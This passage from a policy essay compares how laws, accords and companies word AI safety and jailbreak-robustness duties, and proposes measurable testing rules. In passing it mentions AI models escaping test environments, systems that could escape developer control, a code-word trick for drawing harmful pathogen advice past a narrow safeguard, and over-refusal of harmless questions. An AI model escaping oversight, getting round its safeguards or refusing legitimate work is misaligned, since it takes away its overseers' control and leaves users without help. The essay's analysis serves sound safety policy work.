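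The final Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, requires developers to eliminate or reduce risks through design "in as far as technically feasible". This improves on "as far as possible" by making clear that developers need not do what engineers cannot yet do. But the wording does not mention cost, so read literally, it is stricter than the British ALARP duty, which lets an employer refuse a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to the risk it would reduce.

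Another paragraph of the same article limits the duty to risks that developers can "reasonably" mitigate or eliminate through design or by giving users adequate technical information. A developer who finds a precaution absurdly expensive can therefore argue that the risk falls outside the duty. This is a strange way to make an exception, because the worst risks may be the ones that nobody can reasonably reduce. The requirement that the overall remaining risk be acceptable should cover those risks, but for most high-risk systems the developer is the first to judge what is acceptable.

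Large general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, come under different articles of the Act. If a model poses "systemic risk", its provider must test it with adversarial attacks and reduce the risks. The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how a provider can do this. Signing the code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused.

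The code requires safeguards to be "sufficiently robust under adversarial pressure", and gives jailbreaking as an example. Signatories must set criteria in advance for how much risk they will accept. The criteria include measurable tiers based at least partly on what a model can do, with a safety margin. Signatories may release a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and they must explain their reasoning to the EU's AI Office. In most cases they must also bring in independent evaluators.

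"Sufficiently robust" is no more precise than the phrases that California and New York gave up. But a European provider has to write down what it means by "sufficient" and defend that definition to an official who can disagree. Under the Act, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with $500 million in revenue, either limit would be many times California's maximum for one violation.

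### The White House accord

President Trump has opposed new AI safety regulation, but on September 29, 2026, he and the heads of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers. Companies should have controls that monitor what their models can do, an internal team to check that the controls work, an outside auditor or evaluator to check them again, and an independent board committee to oversee everyone involved.

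One of its demands, which is nearly absolute, is that companies should "ensure" that their models do not hack or gain access to technical systems in unintended ways. If "ensure" means a guarantee, one escape from a test environment would break it. Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had all reported such incidents before they signed.

But the accord created no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that nobody had announced a way to enforce it. A promise of perfect control is easier to sign when breaking it carries no penalty. The companies did acknowledge in the accord that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense.

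The accord originally had no deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the ones that the companies and the administration's AI task force agreed to on December 3. By December 31, 2026, each company is to form its internal team, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for its technical controls. By January 31, 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls. It will also "aim" to have its board committee meet by then to review compliance.

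Anyone can check in January whether a company has hired an auditor, but it will be much harder to tell whether the auditor has found anything out. Stan points out that auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The White House statement, as Reuters reported it in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, refers to "minimum internal standards" but doesn't specify how good a control must be to meet them. If each company writes its own standards, it can make them easier to meet by setting them low.

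The accord also leaves open who counts as an independent auditor. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, warns that two developers could meet the same commitment with assessments of very different quality. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, or leave its biggest risk out of the auditor's instructions. Desai runs a firm that sells AI assessments and would profit from stricter rules about who may do them. The warning is still sound. A similar gap lets food companies pick their own experts to declare an ingredient safe.

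### What replaced near-certainty

Both states and Anthropic replaced the strictest wording mainly with duties to write things down and publish them, while Europe kept a duty to limit risk.

| Where | Earlier demand | What replaced it | What an outsider can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | "Reasonably exclude" a hazardous capability, or accept further duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it | Whether the company keeps its own promises |
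| New York | No release at an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Publish a framework, follow it, and report incidents within 72 hours | The same, and whether reports arrive on time |
| Anthropic | No release if experts find any meaningful catastrophic misuse risk | Risk reports, a roadmap and some outside review | Whether the reports appear, and what reviewers make of them |
| EU | Reduce risk "as far as possible" | Reduce it as far as "technically feasible", until it is acceptable | Whether the provider's reasons satisfy regulators |

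None of the replacements sets a level of robustness, such as a minimum number of expert hours that a safeguard must withstand. Officials can measure only their deadlines, documents and fines. Anthropic's 2024 wording came closest to a measurable duty, because testers could have attached numbers to "realistic" resources and "consistently".

Congress gave up a near-absolute rule when it took pesticides out of the Delaney Clause in 1996, but it still required the EPA to find each residue safe. California and New York also removed their strict wording, but without giving any official the job of deciding whether a model was safe enough to release.

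One explanation, which is partly right, is that legislators could not have written a better test because nobody knew how to measure robustness well in 2024. The most useful comparisons of how long safeguards hold out against experts came later.

It does not explain why audits were left out, however. RAISE, as introduced, would have made developers hire outside auditors to check their compliance, and California's own expert group recommended independent assessment. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that neither state's final law included such a requirement. An auditor needs no new science of robustness to check whether a company ran the tests it promised, so legislators could have required at least that check in 2025.

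## When an absolute rule is the right one

California, New York and Anthropic all gave up wording that came close to an absolute demand. Some researchers and campaigners want stricter wording. They think nobody should build the most powerful AI systems until someone can show that those systems are safe.

### Harms that nobody can undo

Their first argument is that some harms are permanent. Officials argued about saccharin and Red No. 3 for years and could still change the rules afterwards. If an AI system caused human extinction, nobody would be left to write a better rule or receive compensation. In November 2026, four nonprofits sued five AI developers in San Francisco to stop them building more capable models. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the entire insurance industry might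 be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The precautionary principle holds that uncertainty justifies caution, especially when damage could be irreversible. *The Precautionary Principle, Safety Regulation, and AI* (2024), published by the American think tank AEI, lists the usual objections: the principle can distort priorities, justify protectionism and stifle innovation. These objections are strong when the evidence of harm is a doubtful finding of tumours in rats, but much weaker when the harm is extinction, provided the risk is real.

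The second argument is that small chances add up. Suppose each of 20 leading models has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing an irreversible disaster. Over 30 years that makes 600 independent chances, and the probability of at least one disaster is 1 − 0.999^600, or about 45%. If the yearly chance per model is one in a million, that probability falls to 0.06%.

So the chance per model has to be very small, but it doesn't have to be zero. To justify requiring zero, supporters also need to argue that nobody can tell which of the two figures is right. That is a reasonable worry, because no one can run 3,000 trials to measure the risk of extinction.

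The third argument is that developers who choose their own acceptable risk will set it too high, because their owners keep any profits while everyone shares the losses if things go badly. In their complaint, the nonprofits say that no other industry is "granted the right to self-regulate" such dangerous products. They also quote Anthropic's Dario Amodei, who put the chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly" at about 25%.

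His estimate covers the whole industry, and "badly" need not mean that everyone dies. But even if only one-hundredth of that 25% were the chance of everyone dying, spread over 25 years, the yearly risk would be 1 in 10,000, the most that British guidelines tolerate for a member of the public. That is a good reason for someone other than the developer to set the limit, but it justifies a limit of zero only if one also thinks that lobbyists would eventually persuade any official who had discretion to loosen it.

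### Proof instead of testing

In *Provably safe systems* (2023), the physicist Max Tegmark and the AI researcher Steve Omohundro propose a way to meet an absolute demand on artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most mental tasks. People would write a specification, an exact statement of what the system must never do. An AI would then write a program and a mathematical proof that the program meets the specification. Computer chips would run the program only after a much simpler program had checked the proof. One such checker is about 300 lines long, so people could inspect it even if nobody could read the whole proof.

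Tegmark and Omohundro think language models are too messy inside for this kind of proof. They want AI to learn a task as a neural network and then turn what it has learned into ordinary code. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small demonstration in which he and a colleague trained a network to add binary numbers and automatically extracted a program from it. They then proved that the program adds any numbers correctly, though addition is unusually easy to specify.

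They also have a logical argument for insisting on proof. A computer has a finite number of possible states, so if no proof exists that it will never do some forbidden thing, there must be a way to make it do that thing, and a capable enough attacker may find it. This is right in principle, but a proof can exist and be too long for anyone to find. A developer who fails to find one therefore still doesn't know whether the system is safe.

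Tegmark and Omohundro conclude that anyone who wants certainty must "never run versions that don't provably obey" the specification. They accept that this could be expensive, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion or $50 trillion. The larger figure was nearly half of the world's yearly output at the time, which was about $105 trillion.

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) makes a broader proposal that does not always require certainty. The developer of an AI system above some level of danger would have to supply a numerical guarantee, such as an upper limit on the probability of harm. The guarantee would rest on a specification and a "world model", a mathematical description of how the system's actions affect its surroundings. Ideally, society rather than the developer would decide how much risk to accept.

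They compare this with bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Better engineering theory, not just more testing, later cut the failure rate to below 0.4% per decade, which is still not zero. Tegmark's own policy proposal would similarly make it illegal to build AGI without at least a numerical limit on its risk, and he compares this to the rules for new drugs. But the FDA approves many drugs with known side effects, so the comparison supports a strict limit more than an absolute one.

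A proof covers only what someone has formally specified. Suppose a developer proves that a chatbot will never print the name of any pathogen on a list. An attacker can agree on a code word with the chatbot and get harmful instructions about a listed pathogen, and the proof would still hold. A better specification would forbid harmful advice, but Dalrymple and colleagues admit that harmful advice is hard to define, because whether advice does harm depends on complicated facts about the world.

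AI has made the other steps easier. In 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hardest parts were writing the code and proving it correct. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) reports that the leading models of late 2025 crossed a threshold in formal proof. It adds that people need to review specifications more carefully than ever, because a proof checker cannot catch a mistake in the specification. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) explains that engineers can prove particular programs safe for every possible input, even though no single method can sort all programs into safe and unsafe. But such a proof assumes that the mathematical description matches the system the developer runs.

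The gap is widest in biology. Tegmark and Omohundro want DNA synthesis machines to run only with a proof of safety. A software developer who maintains a widely used testing tool replies in *Formal Verification is Overrated* that this would require "a thousand years of progress in microbiology". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that a world model can include its own uncertainty, and that every safety method relies on assumptions, which a proof at least makes explicit. That is a fair defence of the method, but a guarantee that includes a lot of uncertainty is no longer absolute.

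ARIA, a British research agency, has been funding a programme of work on these ideas. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the agency focused the programme on mathematical tools and cybersecurity in May 2026, citing the rapid advance of AI. Cybersecurity is a sensible choice because "nobody gets in without valid credentials" is much easier to specify than "nobody gets hurt".

### Calls for a ban

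Others want development to stop in the meantime. In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence, meaning AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all mental tasks. The ban would last until scientists broadly agreed that developers could build it safely and control it, and the public strongly supported building it. More than 71,000 people have signed the statement. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65* counted five Nobel laureates among them. In the organisers' polling, 64% of people agreed and 5% favoured the status quo, according to thezvi in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

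The nonprofits in San Francisco are asking a court to impose something similar. According to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026), the order they want would stop each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than the best one it had on the day the nonprofits sued. It would also stop AI systems from independently running research into more capable ones. No court had ruled on the case by mid-November.

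The usual objection is that a ban moves the activity elsewhere. Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) reports that the Trump administration has avoided large-scale regulation for fear of losing ground to China. This objection is stronger for AI than it was for food. Banning a dye protects a country's people even if other countries keep eating it, but banning superintelligence doesn't protect them if another country builds it and loses control. A national ban would therefore mainly delay the danger. The length of the delay would depend on how far behind the other developers were and whether their governments also banned it.

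Another objection is that some safety conditions are in effect bans. Eight states have sued OpenAI and want a court to stop it developing self-improving models unless it can ensure that they are "aligned with human values". Nobody knows how to demonstrate this, so if a court took the wording literally, OpenAI would have to stop developing those models. Florida wants to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight, which is a much easier condition to meet because OpenAI could accept an overseer.

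Supporters of a condition may want one that nobody can meet. Someone who believes that self-improving AI could kill everyone, and that no one knows how to control it, should conclude that no such systems should exist for now. Calling the rule a safety standard can also win votes from people who would reject a ban.

But supporters should say openly that they want a ban. Legislators who vote for a standard expect companies to meet it, and when none can, officials come under pressure to reinterpret it or avoid applying it, as EPA did with hazardous air pollutants. If the proposal is openly a ban, people can debate what they would give up, and legislators can write exceptions for medical research and specify what would end the ban. The superintelligence statement does much of this. It uses the word "prohibition" and gives two conditions for lifting it, but it doesn't specify who would judge whether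 scientists agreed.

Supporters could reply that although nobody has met the condition yet, someone might. Tegmark and Omohundro expect a strict rule to make companies invest in safety research, much as drug approval makes drug companies pay for clinical trials. This is a good answer if supporters can describe the evidence that would satisfy them. A drug company knows what sort of trial the FDA wants, but OpenAI can learn very little from the phrase "aligned with human values" about what it would have to show.

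### Three conditions for an absolute rule

An absolute rule is most likely to work if it meets three conditions. It should forbid conduct that someone controls, not an outcome that depends on other people. Outsiders should be able to see whether people comply. And the losses from never doing the forbidden thing should be bearable, because otherwise people will demand exceptions.

| Rule | Does it forbid conduct? | Can outsiders observe compliance? | Is the cost bearable? |
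|---|---|---|---|
| No carcinogenic additive | Yes | Mostly, by testing food and reviewing animal studies | Usually for a dye, but not for saccharin |
| No release of a model without a stated test | Yes | Yes, from test records and the release date | Yes, if the test is reasonably quick |
| No sexual images of children from an image model | Only if it covers what users and developers do | Partly | Yes |
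| No successful jailbreak ever | No | No, only failures are visible | No, if the model is to stay useful |

The food rule passes the test best for colourings, because a manufacturer can use another dye or none. It did worse with saccharin, then the only approved sweetener of its kind, and Congress intervened within a year. A rule can also pass the test and do little good, as did the ban on six apparently harmless flavourings.

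The rule about testing before release is the easiest to obey and check, but it guarantees the least. A developer could run the test, get a terrible result and release the model anyway, unless the rule also specifies which results block a release.

Sexual images of children are the best case for zero tolerance, because honest people lose nothing by giving them up. An absolute rule works better when it governs what people do than when it demands that no image model ever produce such an image, because a determined user might defeat the safeguards. The rule can forbid anyone to request, make or share these images, and forbid developers to train models on them or knowingly let users produce them. A developer could also leave all sexual images out of the training data, which an auditor could check directly. Testing the finished model would be harder, because trying to produce such an image may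 itself be a crime. Filters would also make mistakes, such as blocking a medical illustration, but most people would probably accept them.

The jailbreak rule meets none of the three conditions. Strangers decide how hard to attack, testing cannot confirm that every attack will fail, and the only sure way to comply is to withdraw the model or make it refuse nearly everything. Someone who wants that result should propose a ban on releasing the model. A ban would meet the first two conditions, and people could then debate what would be lost.

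The nonprofits' lawsuit partly follows this approach. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) lists five practices that the complaint calls unlawful. One is developing superintelligence, which is conduct. Another is deploying a system that "can escape" its developer's control, which depends on what the system might do. The order the nonprofits want is mainly about conduct, but a judge would need a way to measure "more capable", since a new model might be better at chemistry and worse at programming.

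The main dispute is over how much harm a ban on superintelligence would do. The Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition* argues that AI tools could still help solve pressing problems without superintelligence, which would make a ban easier to bear. Opponents think a ban would do far more harm, through lost science and the danger of falling behind China. The third condition can't settle this, because someone who expects a 25% chance of disaster will accept almost any sacrifice to avoid it, while someone who expects none will accept very little.

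### Models that nobody can recall

Openly released weights, the numbers a model learns in training, are the hardest case for these conditions, because users can remove the safeguards and the developer can't recall the copies.

Developers can also lose control of weights they never meant to publish. Tegmark and Omohundro recall that when Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, someone leaked its weights within a week, and copies spread through file-sharing networks. An anonymous hacker turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. It failed, but a more capable model might pose a serious threat.

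The irreversible-harm argument also applies, on a smaller scale, to publishing a model's weights. A developer who waits can still publish next month, but published weights can't be taken back. That favours a strict rule, such as a ban on publishing the weights of any model that would give substantial help towards making a biological weapon if its safeguards were removed.

The ban would meet the first condition, because the developer chooses whether to publish. It would largely meet the second, because the public can see when someone publishes a model, though outsiders would also have to check the test. Testing whether the model refuses requests would prove almost nothing, because some users will retrain it to bring out its dangerous abilities, so testers would need to do the same.

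Whether the ban meets the third condition depends on how many models it covers. Open weights let researchers study how models work and let hospitals keep patient data on their own machines. A ban on all open weights would sacrifice these benefits even for models too weak to help anyone make a weapon. A ban limited to the few models that fail the test would sacrifice much less, especially if people could still use those models through a service with safeguards.

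Even this narrower ban has two serious weaknesses. First, people may find better ways to retrain a model after its release, so a model that passed the test in January might fail it in December. By then nobody could withdraw it, so the test needs a wide safety margin. Second, a developer in another country might publish an equally dangerous model. The first country would then have the drawbacks of its ban but little of the protection.

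Tegmark and Omohundro would deal with both problems by requiring powerful chips everywhere to run only programs that have a proof of safety. This would need a worldwide agreement and new chips, and it would give whoever wrote the specification great power over what other people could compute.

A more modest option is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, as with the protein models that the UK AI Security Institute reported on. Further training can undo this protection, but in an openly released image model it may last longer than any filter. A user can delete a filter in minutes, but would have to find new images and retrain the model to restore what was left out.

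## How to write a robustness requirement that can be met and checked

No developer can meet a requirement that no jailbreak ever succeed, but a requirement to "take reasonable care" gives an inspector little to measure. Legislators who want a rule between these two can learn from American drinking-water law, a Supreme Court case about sewage, and a Chinese standard that already sets numerical requirements for a chatbot's refusals.

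### A goal of zero and a limit above it

Under the US Safe Drinking Water Act, EPA sets a health goal and a legal limit for most contaminants it regulates. The goal is normally zero for substances that cause cancer. The National Law Review notes that the goals are not enforceable. Water companies have to obey the limit, which EPA sets as close to the goal as is feasible, taking cost into account.

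In April 2024 EPA issued its first enforceable drinking water limits for PFAS, a family of long-lasting industrial chemicals that researchers have linked to cancer and developmental harm in children, according to the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Environmental Justice Tracker*. For two of these chemicals, PFOA and PFOS, the goal is zero, but the enforceable limit is 4 parts per trillion, about the smallest amount laboratories can reliably measure. Tap water with 3 parts per trillion of either chemical is therefore legal, even though it doesn't meet the goal.

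The limit stays the same until EPA publicly revises it, whereas the Delaney Clause became stricter as laboratories learned to detect smaller amounts. If measuring a contaminant is impractical, the Act lets EPA require a treatment method instead of a limit. An AI law could likewise specify what developers have to do when a safeguard is hard to measure.

In May 2026 EPA proposed giving some water companies until 2031 to meet the PFOA and PFOS limits, two years longer than before. Morgan Lewis' *EPA Proposes Two New Rulemakings Set to Shape Safe Drinking Water Act* (2026) explains that companies would have to apply for the extra time. Those with more than 12 parts per trillion in their water would have to reduce people's exposure in the meantime. The limits would stay at 4 parts per trillion.

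On the same day, EPA proposed to scrap its limits on four other PFAS, arguing that it had issued them unlawfully. A federal appeals court had already refused several EPA requests to strike down those limits, according to Bloomberg Government's *EPA Plan Would Revoke Limits on Four PFAS in Drinking Water*. EPA intended to finalise both proposals during 2026. For PFOA and PFOS, it could respond to complaints about cost by moving a deadline without changing the limits, but its proposal for the other four shows that a government can still try to abandon a numeric limit.

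### San Francisco's sewage permit

In March 2025 the Supreme Court ruled five to four for San Francisco in a dispute over its sewage permit. The Washington Times (2025) reported that the permit ran to 300 pages and that, according to the city, it already set out in detail what the city had to do. But the permit also contained general terms that forbade the city to contribute to a breach of water quality standards. According to SCOTUSblog's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the Court held that EPA could not make a permit holder responsible for the quality of the water it discharges into.

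Justice Samuel Alito, writing for the majority, objected that a city could do everything in its power to prevent pollution and still face penalties. Other polluters may use the same water, so the city does not fully control the result. EPA argued that it should not have to work out what San Francisco needed to do. Alito replied that the agency had the expertise and resources to work it out, according to Bloomberg Law's *High Court Rejects EPA Sewage Permits in San Francisco Win*.

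Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, thought the majority had misread the word "limitations" in the Clean Water Act, which allows EPA to impose them. In a passage quoted in Ballotpedia's *City and County of San Francisco v. Environmental Protection Agency*, she called it commonplace for a limitation to set an end result and leave the method to the recipient. An employer can cap a travel budget at $1,000, for instance, without choosing the hotel. Barrett also warned that without end-result limitations, EPA might delay or refuse permits that cities need. Alito answered that water quality would not suffer if EPA did its job.

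The ruling interprets one statute and does not bind anyone who writes an AI law, but both sides have a point that applies to AI. A rule that no jailbreak may succeed has the fault Alito described, because it punishes a developer for what strangers do. However, his solution depends on a regulator that knows what to require. EPA has studied sewage for half a century, whereas an AI regulator would usually know less about a model's safeguards than the developer does, so it might lock in a poor method if it dictated one.

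The ruling left EPA free to limit what comes out of the city's pipes. Such a limit concerns a result, but the city controls that result and an inspector can measure it. The AI equivalent would set a limit on how a model performs in a defined test and let the developer choose its safeguards.

### China's refusal rates

The Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2025), or GB/T 45654-2025, sets out such a test for chatbots and other generative AI services. It took effect on November 1, 2025. The test uses two banks of at least 500 questions each, one that the model must refuse and one that it must answer. A tester picks at least 300 questions at random from each bank. The model should refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second.

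The figures appear only in an appendix marked "for reference". The main text requires a model to refuse questions that are obviously extreme or obviously seek illegal content, and to answer all others, with no allowance for mistakes. The standard therefore combines an absolute rule with a test that a company can pass, but unlike American water law, it does not make clear which of the two is binding.

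The standard serves political censorship as well as safety. The questions a model should refuse include those that invite incitement against the state, and the questions it should answer include some on China's political system and its "heroic martyrs". The 5% ceiling therefore stops a company from avoiding trouble by refusing to discuss China at all. Other countries would want different questions, but the pair of limits is worth copying because a developer could meet either one alone by refusing everything or nothing, but would need a decent filter to meet both.

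But a fixed bank of questions misses a lot, because it measures how a model responds to a question asked once, while a real attacker rewords the question after each refusal. The standard calls for new questions at least once a month, but an attacker can try hundreds of wordings in a day. It also suggests that developers use a bank of risky questions to improve the model and then retest it. That is good engineering, but the retest is weak evidence of robustness if it reuses the same questions.

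A model can also pass on average while failing completely on one subject. The bank of questions to refuse has to cover 17 kinds of risk, with at least 20 questions on each. If a bank of 500 has 20 questions on terrorism, a sample of 300 will contain about 12 of them. A model can answer 15 of the 300 and still reach 95%, so one that answered every question on terrorism but refused the rest would usually pass.

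A model can also pass by luck, because the test uses a sample of 300 questions. A model that would answer 7% of all the forbidden questions has about a one-in-ten chance of passing. The standard's predecessor, a 2024 technical document translated by the Georgetown University think tank CSET, also called for a bank of refusal questions, so developers have had time to get used to this kind of test.

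### Naming the harm, the attacker and the measure

The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for evaluating misuse safeguards of frontier AI systems* sets out five principles as a step-by-step plan, which begins with a clear statement of what the safeguards have to achieve and ends with a judgment about whether the evidence is good enough. The institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* gives an example of a complete safety case. In it, an imaginary developer measures how much effort red-teamers need to beat its safeguards, then estimates how many real attackers that much effort would deter.

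A law can follow the same order and define the harm first. "Harmful output" is too vague for a tester to apply, while "help with making or releasing a biological weapon" is narrow enough to write test questions about. The law should also describe the attacker. Otherwise a developer could fail because an intelligence agency spent a year on the problem, or pass because an amateur gave up after a few hours.

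An official, not the developer, should decide which models are dangerous enough for the rule to apply. Otherwise developers could exempt themselves, as American food companies do with ingredients they consider "generally recognized as safe". The rule should also cover models already on the market, because exempting them would favour older products, as the EPA's use of the Delaney Clause did with pesticides.

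A robustness requirement needs to define how a jailbreak is measured as carefully as it defines the harm. A law that mentions a "jailbreak" without defining one would be as unstable as the "no residue" rule for DES, which depended on the chemical test in use. One possible definition compares the jailbroken model's answers with those of the same model with its safeguards switched off, as Anthropic did in its bounty programme. If the jailbroken model gives less than half as much relevant detail on most questions, the attacker has had little success.

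### A threshold and enough time to test it

New York's governor complained that a ban on "unreasonable risk" was too vague. A numerical limit would have fixed that, but it has to come with a confidence level, because a test on a small sample can produce a good result by luck.

Counting individual attempts is misleading, since attackers learn from each failure. A regulator could instead treat one tester's whole week of work as a single trial. Testers can learn from their own failures during the week, and if they don't share notes, their results are much closer to independent. Suppose 30 testers each spend 40 hours on a model and none succeeds. If one in ten such people could break it within a week, the chance of 30 failures would be 0.9^30, or about 4%. The regulator can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than one in ten such people could break the model in a week.

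This test takes 1,200 hours of skilled work, less than red-teamers spent on the last of Anthropic's filter designs. To show with the same confidence that fewer than one person in a hundred could succeed, a regulator would need 299 testers and nearly 12,000 hours. Legislators who want a stricter threshold should know how much testing it would require.

The law also has to guarantee testers a minimum number of hours. In *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, miclchen collects published dates and reports that outside testers often work to the launch schedule. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, had eight days with early versions of GPT-5.5, and the UK institute got Claude Sonnet 4.5 a week before its release. Not all of this work concerned safeguards, but a jailbreak test under the same schedule would be just as short. Without a minimum, the developer who allows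 the least testing is likely to get the cleanest result, much as a food additive can stay on sale if no one has studied it.

A regulator could base the threshold on what the best existing safeguards achieve, as Congress told EPA to do for air pollutants in 1990. In FAR.AI's tests, two leading models withstood attacks that easily beat two others. A limit near the level of the better two would be demanding, but developers could not call it impossible to meet.

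### Who tests, and what they may see

Independent testing is worth little if the developer can choose the testers, limit what they see and edit what they publish. Two AI companies announced new arrangements covering all three in the autumn of 2026.

In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR was getting access similar to an employee's. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*, reports that the six researchers have company laptops, office space and much the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require cuts in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a cut was justified.

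Anthropic compared METR's researchers to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. The comparison is too generous, because bank examiners work for the government and the bank cannot choose them. Anthropic has sensible criteria for independence, including that evaluators should not hold shares in the company. But it invited METR in, and a less careful company could invite someone less critical.

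The terms mattered in November, when METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic wanted to avoid helping rival developers. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk and list what it could not discuss. Readers therefore know how much is missing, but they cannot check the reasoning.

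OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. In September its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access". OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on November 16, names four organisations: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six of its staff will work inside OpenAI for four months, with limits on what they can see. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to review the company's own tests.

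Conversations with staff are the most restricted part. If an employee not on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read the company's internal messages. She said employees "help you find your blind spots". OpenAI replied that there was no established standard for such work, that evaluators could ask to speak to other employees, and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time.

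Apollo also cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily chosen good partners, but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise. He also thought Goodfire's part looked much like contract work, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers.

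All of this mainly concerns how models behave during training and inside the company, not how well safeguards resist outsiders. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that deep access matters for studying this behavior because a badly behaved model could do damage inside a company long before its release, when nobody outside has tested it.

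Jailbreak testers need a different kind of access. They should attack the product through ordinary accounts, as a criminal would. They also need a version without safeguards for comparison, and the monitoring records that show whether the developer noticed their attacks. Reading every internal message is less important, though private interviews would still help, because an employee may know of a weakness that the testers missed. The results should also be easier to publish, because a finding such as "one tester in 30 succeeded" reveals no trade secrets, and the testers can withhold the jailbreak itself until the developer has fixed it.

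### False refusals and two levels of access

A robustness rule without a limit on false refusals rewards the developer who blocks the most requests. It could also provoke a backlash like the one that kept saccharin on the market, if doctors and programmers found that their tools had stopped answering.

An overall limit on refusals of harmless questions isn't enough, because a filter can meet it and still be useless to virologists. The law should set a separate limit for each profession that works close to the forbidden subject. Professional bodies could supply the harmless test questions, because they know what their members ask.

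In some fields, no filter can separate honest requests from dangerous ones by their wording. Anthropic's release of one model in two forms, Fable 5 for the public and the less restricted Mythos 5 for a small group, suggests how a law could deal with this. The law could apply the jailbreak test to the public version. There is little point in testing safeguards that the developer has removed, so for the small group's version the law could instead require the developer to check who the users are, keep records of what they do, and close accounts that look stolen.

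Restricted access has its own failure rate. If 5,000 researchers had access and an outsider got into one account in every thousand each year, five outsiders a year would get a model with fewer safeguards. The identity checks also have to exist before a law relies on them. Otherwise, the developer may have to suspend the model for everyone, as Anthropic did under the export controls of June 2026.

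### After release

Passing a test in January gives a developer no reason to respond to a jailbreak that appears in March. The law should set deadlines for fixing jailbreaks, to avoid delays like the 35 years the FDA took over Red No. 3.

Short deadlines for fixes are realistic. According to *OpenAI partners with US CAISI and UK AISI to strengthen AI safety* (2025), a US government testing centre found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent and an attack that got past its protections about half the time. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. Retraining a filter against a new kind of jailbreak may take longer, but a developer can block public access to the affected topic while it retrains the filter.

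Repair deadlines help only with jailbreaks the developer knows about, so the law should also require the developer to detect attackers. The regulator can measure detection during testing by having the developer flag suspicious accounts without closing them, then counting how many testers the developer flagged.

A robustness test goes out of date. In 2024 UK AISI listed outside developments that might call for a new evaluation, including new ways to get around safeguards. A law could require a new test at fixed intervals, after any major change to the model, and whenever the regulator adds an attack method to a published list. Farmers kept using old pesticides for years partly because nobody had to retest those pesticides on a schedule.

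A fixed threshold also gives developers no reason to exceed it. A duty to add any further safeguard that is reasonably practicable would give them one, and the British asbestos experience suggests that such duties can work. The danger, as British nuclear regulation shows, is that each improvement becomes the next minimum whether or not it was worth the money. To guard against this, the law should weigh the burden on honest users as well as on the developer, and should let the regulator tighten the threshold only by a published decision.

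### An exception for trivial leaks

Some jailbreaks give an attacker nothing new. A rule with no exception for them will tempt officials to invent one, as the FDA did for dyes in the 1980s. Legislators can avoid this by writing the exception into the law.

They should also name the official who decides on exceptions. With those dyes, outsiders could only infer who had overruled the FDA's food safety centre. If the official must sign and publish the reasons for each exception, critics know whom to challenge. The official should consider all the leaked answers together, because details that look harmless separately may add up to a dangerous recipe.

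### A model clause

Suppose a draft law contains the sentence "The model shall not be capable of being jailbroken." The table shows how a drafter might rewrite that sentence for biological weapons. The numbers are illustrative, and a real regulator would have to choose its own after studying the threat.

| Part | Illustrative wording |
|---|---|
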